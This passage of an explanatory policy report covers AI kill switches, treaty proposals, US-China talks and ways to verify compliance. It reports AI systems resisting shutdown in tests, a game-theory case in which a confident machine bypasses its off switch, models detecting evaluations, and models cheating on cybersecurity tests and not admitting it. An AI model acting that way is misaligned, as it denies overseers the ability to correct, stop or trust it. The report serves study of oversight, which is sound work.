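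Someone must also have the authority to stop the system even if nobody understands the fault yet. Knight had no adequate written procedure for such an emergency, so its staff tried to repair a system they should have disconnected. An automatic limit avoids this delay, as it did at Citigroup, but only for dangers that people have foreseen and can measure. A bank can set a maximum order size, but nobody has an equally simple limit that would catch an AI agent misusing a password.

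Even a person with full authority will hesitate if stopping is expensive. Suppose a shutdown costs $100 million and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. Stopping is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%, so up to 99 out of 100 justified stops could be false alarms. Few managers could keep their jobs after that many. If the shutdown cost $1 billion, because hospitals and banks relied on the model, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 10% to justify stopping.

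OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in, and its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company described "great cost and delays" to its research. But pausing research is easier than switching off a model that customers use every day. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a software executive argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down could do more damage than the incident. He would rather cut off one agent's access to one system.

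That is a good argument for having smaller switches, but not for doing without a large one. A company could also keep an older model ready to take over, an option mentioned in the American bill. This would make a shutdown less disruptive, so people would be more willing to order one.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

A switch must also reach every running copy, which is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can remove its download page and change the licence, but it cannot delete files on other people's computers. If 1,000 people had downloaded a dangerous model and 99% of them deleted it, ten people would still have it, and any of them could make more copies.

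In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate. Even a model with a trillion weights can fit on an ordinary drive, since it takes up 500 gigabytes when each weight is stored at half a byte.

Financial regulators can rely on exchanges to refuse orders from a faulty algorithm wherever it runs, but AI has no equivalent of an exchange. Governments could ask cloud companies to stop hosting a particular model, which would make it harder to run on a large scale. Some researchers also propose building switches into the chips. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model as an online service, so a company that only published weights would apparently escape it. The homeland security secretary could revise the definitions, but that would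 not recall copies of weights already published.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three drastic options for governments if an uncontrolled AI had already spread around the world. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could damage electronics over a wide area, but they would also damage power grids and everything that depends on them. Governments could try to shut down the internet, but it consists of many independent networks and was built to keep working when parts fail. They could also release other AI programs to hunt down the rogue system or take over the computers it needs, but they might lose control of those programs too.

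Vermeer found none of these options promising, and all could do enormous harm. His study analyzes hypothetical cases, so it cannot show how a real attempt would go. But it suggests that governments should not count on a last resort once a dangerous system has spread.

### When would a machine let people switch it off?

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, even after clear instructions to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), uses a simple model to work out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

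Suppose an action is worth +1 to the human with a probability of 0.7 and −2 otherwise, and that stopping is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring yields 0.7 on average. The machine does better by leaving the switch with the human, who can tell whether the action is good.

However, a machine that maximizes expected value may bypass the switch if it is confident and the human makes mistakes. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one −2 and a blocked one 0. The machine is 99% sure that its action is good, and the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Acting now yields 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. Deferring yields 0.99 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 2, or about 0.79, mostly because the human would block 20% of good actions.

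With these payoffs, the machine defers until it is about 89% sure. If the human made mistakes only 5% of the time, it would defer until it was about 97% sure, so better overseers make the switch safer. Higher stakes also favor deferring. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −2, the machine that is 99% sure would get −0.01 by acting and 0.59 by deferring.

The weakness is that the machine relies on its own estimate. If it is 99% sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 70% of the time, it will act and get 0.1 on average, when deferring to the same fallible human would have yielded 0.44. It would bypass the switch in the kind of case where people need one. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) also shows that a machine may ignore a shutdown command if its designers have made mistakes in its model of what humans want. The game also assumes that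 the machine is trying to serve the human. A system with a different goal may gain nothing from human advice and lose any chance of achieving that goal if it is switched off.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to accept shutdown regardless of such a calculation, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). In the example above, a model that was rightly 99% sure would lose 0.18 by obeying, while one that was wrongly sure would gain 0.34. That loss is reasonable when the possible harm is large. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Its developers will then face the problem in the coin experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, because a model that accepts shutdown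 throughout training may still have learned something other than the rule.

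## Proposed treaties on advanced AI and the talks so far

A kill switch cannot recall model weights that have already spread, so some researchers want governments to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, possibly for decades.

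### The MIRI draft

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and can perform up to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about 15 days and the ban threshold in four years. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore pass the monitoring threshold quite easily, but not the ban threshold.

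Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would watch them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The United States and China would run the agreement at first, as a council of two that could admit others. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The head of the treaty's agency could change the computing limits immediately, but the change would need the council's approval to last beyond 30 days. Changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention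 take much longer. However, a challenge inspection under the draft treaty would need the support of a majority of the council, whereas one under the Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council object.

Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, Scher and colleagues would let them use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The book's draft calls such steps "protective actions" and compares the danger from a non-member that builds a superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange. Such wording could allow sabotage and air strikes, with the drawbacks seen in Iraq and Iran. The threat of force would be weakest between the United States and China, where it matters most, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. The main penalty between them would be a renewed race, as in Gan's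 model.

### What a delay would buy

A limit on computing delays dangerous systems but does nothing to align them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in about four years, and anyone with approval could train it. If research limits slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same drop would take about 11 years. A single discovery could remove much of that delay. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

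The value of the delay depends on how much safety research achieves in that time. If each year of research had a 10% chance of producing a reliable way to align superintelligence, four years would give a 34% chance of success and 11 years a 69% chance. With a yearly chance of 2%, the figures would be 8% and 20%. Research might go faster without a race, or slower because nobody could study more capable models.

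Some AI companies hope to have AI do much of the alignment research, in which case a long halt would also delay the researchers' best tool. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while stronger ones may be misaligned themselves. They would rather not gamble on finding a system that is both capable enough to help and safe to trust.

Their plan also has to start before a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. They concede that limits on training will not be enough after that. Governments would also have to control how people run models, which is far more intrusive. Such a model may be close. Wagman (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the growing role of AI in AI development when he called for a slowdown in September 2026.

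Someone also has to decide when the delay can end. Scher and colleagues would wait for a strong scientific consensus on alignment, backed by years of successful research, and for good controls on misuse. Finke thinks governments cannot write an accurate test yet, so he would impose the computing limit for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. He would let a member leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

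If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the limit for two more or let it end. A government that wants to race could therefore escape the limit simply by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Under the Iran deal's snapback, by contrast, deadlock restored the penalties. An AI treaty could likewise keep its limits in place during a deadlock, though fewer governments would sign it. Finke also assumes that members could not physically halt one another's projects, so they would comply mainly out of fear for their reputations.

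### Milder designs

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a conditional treaty in 2025. It would let developers train models above a computing threshold if they accepted audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

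This design sacrifices less than a ban would if the danger turns out to be small, but it needs evaluators who can recognise danger and have the power to act. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main American testing agency at $15 million. Britain's has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China still has no evaluator with clear authority over frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

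Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs. These might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing. If a sign appeared, the two countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development before a model became dangerous. Rivals may find it easier to agree on when to slow down than on how fast to develop AI. But they would have to agree that a sign had appeared just when they had the most to lose by stopping.

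Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, proposed a standards body in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. FATF assesses countries' laws against money laundering rather than inspecting banks, and it blacklists countries whose laws are inadequate. Banks then avoid those countries. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to FATF's standards.

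An international AI body could set safety standards, check whether members' published laws meet them, and ask members to trade AI technology only with countries that comply. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Trager thinks governments could create the body within months. The idea fits the evidence that treaties on trade and finance work better than most, and the Montreal Protocol also used trade to encourage countries to join. But a law does not prove that companies obey it, and a government could pass an excellent law while running a secret project. Cutting off the United States or China would also be much harder than isolating a small economy.

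| Proposal | Failure it mainly addresses | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Loss of control of a superintelligence | Export controls and sanctions, then disruption |
| Limits with planned exit (Finke) | The same, plus ending the limits too early | Mostly reputation |
| Conditional treaty (Existential Risk Observatory) | Loss of control | Safety institutes can pause development |
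| Agreed warning signs (Wagman) | Loss of control, biological and cyber misuse | Penalties that make cheating unattractive |
| Standards body (Trager) | Misuse and accidents at poorly regulated companies | Blacklists and trade restrictions |

### The leaders' call

So far, governments have only issued statements. Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 under the names of 22 leaders and ministers, who represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

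The call does not propose a ban, a limit on computing or any penalty. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The signatories still have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, which supplies chip-making machines that the leading manufacturers need.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). Relations then worsened. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the charge groundless.

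The two leaders nevertheless formally set up the dialogue at their Washington summit later that month. They also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing the agreement in almost identical words. The next exchange was due in November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Earlier that day Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Apart from the understanding on military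 AI, the meeting produced few commitments that either government could be held to.

Trump sounded more open afterwards. He said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). His position may be more consistent than it sounds, since a president can reject a global regulator and still accept a limited deal with one rival. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

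In the United States, the newest commitments come from companies. On 3 December Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia met Trump administration officials. The White House said afterwards that the companies would have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A few days earlier OpenAI had called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which developers would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The companies can still change their minds, and none of this binds companies in China.

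### An incident channel without a definition

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

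Even without a definition, the channel gives each government someone to call. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government now has a clear way to assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A call could provide that assurance, much as the Cold War hotlines could.

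But a government must know what happened before it can explain it. Suppose that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face on 8 July. China could have called the US government to ask whether it was under attack, but OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The US government might have been unable to answer China for 12 days, or longer if OpenAI had not reported what it found.

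A definition would also make it harder for a government to stay silent after losing control of its own system. Without a definition, the government can decide that the event does not qualify. It may well want to, since a warning would be embarrassing and could reveal what its models can do.

### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argues that China has already rejected a slowdown and that the Cold War is a poor precedent. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, the United States would give up its lead for a promise it could not verify. Sacks put that lead at six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, so a secret project would not need long to overtake the United States.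 China's one-party state could probably hide such a project more easily than the United States, where the press and the courts are freer.

Treaty advocates accept part of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But they think compliance can be checked, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Wagman argues that verification only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that IAEA inspectors already work in China's civil nuclear industry, so China does not reject foreign inspection on principle. Sacks's argument depends heavily on the technical question of whether inspectors could monitor chips as they do uranium.

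### China's objection

Chinese officials see calls for a slowdown as a way to preserve American dominance. Amodei's essay helped their argument, since he wanted to slow AI down worldwide while keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook", the Associated Press reports. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States also tightened its rules on China's remote access to advanced chips, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026). A country that is behind has reason to distrust a proposal to stop from the country that is ahead, especially when its rival is also trying to hold it back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved a similar advantage by letting the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them.

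The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem. Its ceiling is below the current frontier in both countries, so American companies could no longer use their larger supply of chips to train bigger models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", which makes it fairer to China but much harder to win support for in Washington. A slowdown that kept the chip restrictions would be easier to win support for there but less fair to China.

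Each government also wants the other to go first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. A Chinese account linked to state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules bind its own companies.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

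A halt would also delay new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and the book's draft would let two-thirds of its council approve larger training runs for uses such as medicine. They think the remaining losses are worth accepting because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. But a treaty's benefit is only the part of that risk it removes, which again depends on how people use the time. The case for decades of lost progress would be much weaker if a halt cut the risk from 10% to 9% than if it cut it to 1%.

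Critics also fear that a treaty would give governments too much power. Officials would know where the chips are, approve training runs and keep track of researchers, and an authoritarian government could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But their proposed agreement would initially let two governments decide who may train advanced AI, and it sets no date for them to give up that power.

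## How compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

David Sacks is partly right that the United States could not verify an AI slowdown. Inspectors could start work in data centres almost immediately, but they would see much that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. Methods that would reveal less are still mainly designs. Governments therefore have to decide how much secrecy they would give up for an early agreement, the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control.

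*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware. The ratings are based on published work, so they may miss progress that chip makers or intelligence agencies have kept secret. The last column gives the rating for the methods that matter most here.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
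| Trade records and a chip registry | Chips that go missing after they leave the factory | Who owns how many chips | Trade records usable now, registry near-term |
| Power readings and satellites | Large data centres | Their location and size | Usable now for rough detection |
| Inspectors on site | Undeclared chips or work at a known site | Potentially everything there | Usable now |
| Location checks on chips | Chips that have left their declared region | Where data centres are | Near-term |
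| Re-running samples of training | False records of what chips did | Code, data and weights, unless a secure shared site does the work | Needs research |
| Meters and locks inside chips | Computing beyond an agreed total | Little, if both sides trust the chip | Needs research |

### Following the chips

Very few factories can make the chips that frontier training needs. In 2023 Taiwan's TSMC dominated the most advanced production, and Samsung and Intel were its only rivals. A registry would give each chip an identifier at the factory and track it until it was destroyed, much as New START did with missiles. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes requiring the leading producers to hand over their production and sales records, then comparing the total with the computing power each country declares. A gap would mean someone had lost or hidden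 chips.

The records would be weakest for chips sold before the registry existed and for those smuggled through third countries. China would also have to disclose the records of its own chip makers, whose output will matter more as they catch up.

Regulators could check where a chip is by sending it a coded question from several servers and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research acknowledges that a well-resourced government could extract the secret key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location.

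### How small a hidden project could be

The fewer chips a violation takes, the better the tracking has to be. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed.

| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

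The 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored therefore pose little threat at first, but a thousand chips are a serious problem. A thousand would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which any large company could afford, and would fit in an ordinary building.

Satellites and electricity meters would probably miss a project of that size. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, a little over half the draft's limit. Its training drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 home chargers for electric cars. By contrast, a site with 100,000 chips needs more than 100 megawatts and gives off heat visible in infrared images. Even there, inspectors could not tell AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing by power readings alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would cause false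 alarms.

Inspectors would also have to check how the large sites are used after finding them. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a banned run overnight and be used to answer customers' questions for the rest of the year.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

The simplest way to find out what happens at a known site is to send inspectors. They could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. MIRI thinks inspections could start almost immediately with current technology, if governments allowed them. But inspections require many staff, and inspectors cannot see how the chips are used after a visit ends.

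AI Frontiers goes much further and proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and computing records, question employees, and use AI to search the files for violations. This would let them enforce detailed rules that counting chips could not check, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

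The drawback is that a rival government would learn nearly everything. AI Frontiers argues that companies' secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, and that spies can steal the rest. That is probably true of many research ideas, but an inspector could read whole archives rather than the pieces a spy gets. If the agreement collapsed, the country that was behind would re-enter the race with the leader's methods. Some of these companies also work for their countries' armed forces, so inspectors might see military projects. Companies could protect some of this information with the managed access that chemical plants use, but this would give a cheat more places to hide things.

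None of this reveals an undeclared site. Governments would need intelligence or people willing to talk to find one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes simple enough to use early, but cannot say how well they would work. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each independently has a one-in-500 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 33%, just enough to deter cheating in Gan's model.

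The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely on that figure. Biopreparat had more than 50,000 staff and operated for 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik fled to Britain and exposed it. If it was that large throughout, the chance of any one employee coming forward in a given year was about 1 in 800,000. Many of its employees probably did not know what they were working on, and those who did had good reason to fear the state.

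### Checking what the chips did

A data centre can log its work for inspectors, but its owner could falsify the logs. A verifier could catch this by re-running part of the work. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and records which data it uses next. The verifier trains one saved copy on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

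The verifier can re-run a random sample of the recorded computing rather than all of it. Suppose that a data centre with 100,000 chips runs for a year at the speed assumed above and hides one run of 10²⁴ operations, about 0.08% of the year's computing, behind false records. If re-running always exposed a false record, about 490 random samples of equal size would give a 32% chance of discovery, and about 2,900 would give 90%.

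Re-running calculations would not expose every false record. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so a verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. A cheat might also design false records that pass a partial check. Because the verifier needs the company's code, data and weights, researchers propose a small computing site that both governments guard, where the checks could run without either side taking anything away. Nobody has yet shown that this works for frontier training.

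Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes cryptography that can prove something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Such proofs exist, but according to work that Ansari cites, producing one for a whole training run would take an impractical amount of extra computing.

Other methods detect training from outward signs, such as power use and network traffic. Software that monitors both has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, in tests where the machines' owners were not trying to fool it. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that both governments could vet and attach to the cables between chips, to compare the traffic with the declared work. The devices could work with existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware.

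Some proposals would restrict communication between servers, because training normally needs much more of it than answering users' questions does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that current prototypes of these restrictions would probably fail. Much of reinforcement learning, a common training method, consists of having a model attempt tasks and scoring the results, which can continue under the restrictions.

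### Meters and locks inside chips

Chips could do some of the monitoring themselves. An H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are designed for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's software can tamper with them. A stronger design adds a separate processor in a sealed case that erases the processor's secrets if someone breaks in. This processor would count operations and could stop the chip when a licence expired. Another design spreads 10,000 small locks across the chip, each of which needs regular permission to keep working. Each lock would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

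These mechanisms could confirm that a company had stayed within a limit without revealing its model to anyone. But China would have to trust that an American chip contained no hidden way to spy on it or switch it off, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. A lock that needed permission from several governments would ease the fear of being cut off, though nobody has worked out the details.

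Tampering is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but Ansari thinks altering thousands one by one is implausible. The bigger danger is a flaw that someone adds at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. For other tampering, it may be enough that the chip shows evidence of it afterward, as the IAEA's seals do.

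Time is the main problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop such chips and another 4 years before enough of them are in use. If work began now, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose these features only while a few companies dominate chip-making, and Ansari estimates that this leverage could fade between about 2032 and 2036.

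The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, more optimistically, that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two estimates are compatible, because an early system could rely on inspectors and devices outside the chip while engineers worked on the rest.

### A fixed limit weakens

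Even a perfect count of operations becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. The 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in 67 days instead of five years. A treaty could lower its limit to match, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips, eventually in offices and university departments.

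Progress may be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. If algorithmic efficiency also improved 1.9 times as fast, the three years in the example would shrink to 19 months. But benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and their scores may exaggerate the real improvement.

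A limit on training runs also misses other ways to make a model more capable. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. Developers can also let a model spend longer on each answer, or train a small model on a larger one's output. And companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far behind the frontier, but the trend makes it harder to check compliance by looking for large data centers.

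### Checking that a model is safe

A treaty that allowed powerful models as long as they were safe would avoid some of these problems, but its inspectors would have to judge how a model behaves. They would first have to check that they had the right model, since a company could submit a weaker one. They might be able to use secure hardware to confirm that the weights being tested match those in use. In April 2026, however, Ansari found that the leading version of this hardware did not yet support work spread over several chips, which frontier models require.

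The model may also detect that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated review linked the model's awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic did not report how those choices changed, so outsiders cannot tell how far to discount its good results.

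Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut pollution only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. AI inspectors could similarly study records of ordinary use, but the behaviour they fear most may be too rare to appear there. The records may also become less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports signs from tests of unreleased models that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

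Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five tried to cheat, for instance by looking up answers online. When asked about it afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI does not think the models meant to deceive anyone. Even so, a high score may not reflect real skill, and an inspector could not rely on the model's own account to find out whether it does.

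Even a model that behaved the same in tests as in use would be hard to certify as safe. If it passed 3,000 random tests without a failure, inspectors could be 95% confident only that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, and a popular model might face the tested situation thousands of times a day. Tests can therefore give much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Evaluators inside the company

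Outsiders learn more if they can watch a model's development as well as test the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started work inside the company, somewhat like the inspectors who lived beside Soviet and American missile plants. The six METR staff have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

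Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to redact material in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need permission to publish.

METR's separate study of the pace of progress shows the value and limits of access. After 11 weeks with internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast development was accelerating. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*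 (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. If such reports became evidence under a treaty, China would also have to trust METR, an American nonprofit that an American company had chosen. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

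Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside an AI company, the analyst Poe Zhao writes in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express).

### Designs for an inspectorate

American and Chinese researchers have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that someone can check. It describes three approaches, which are roughly oversight by inspectors and evaluators, proof from cryptographic or re-run records, and monitoring of infrastructure (chips and data centres). The paper treats these approaches as complementary and calls for research that both countries can trust.

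Combining methods can make up for weak ones. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers: security features in chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If each had a 10% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have a 47% chance. The combined chance would be lower if one trick could defeat several layers, or if a government able to silence its engineers could also tamper with the sensors.

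Governments can prepare before they agree on any limits. In his earlier study of nuclear treaties, Baker recommended two steps. One is to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' data. The other is to set up a modest verification system soon, with legal powers to expand it quickly if governments later want more. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. The first step has support within the industry. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build such tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

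Andersson Sundén and colleagues have sketched what the permanent organisation might look like. A global network would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites. They would visit other sites when a government asked, or automatically when the network detected unusual activity.

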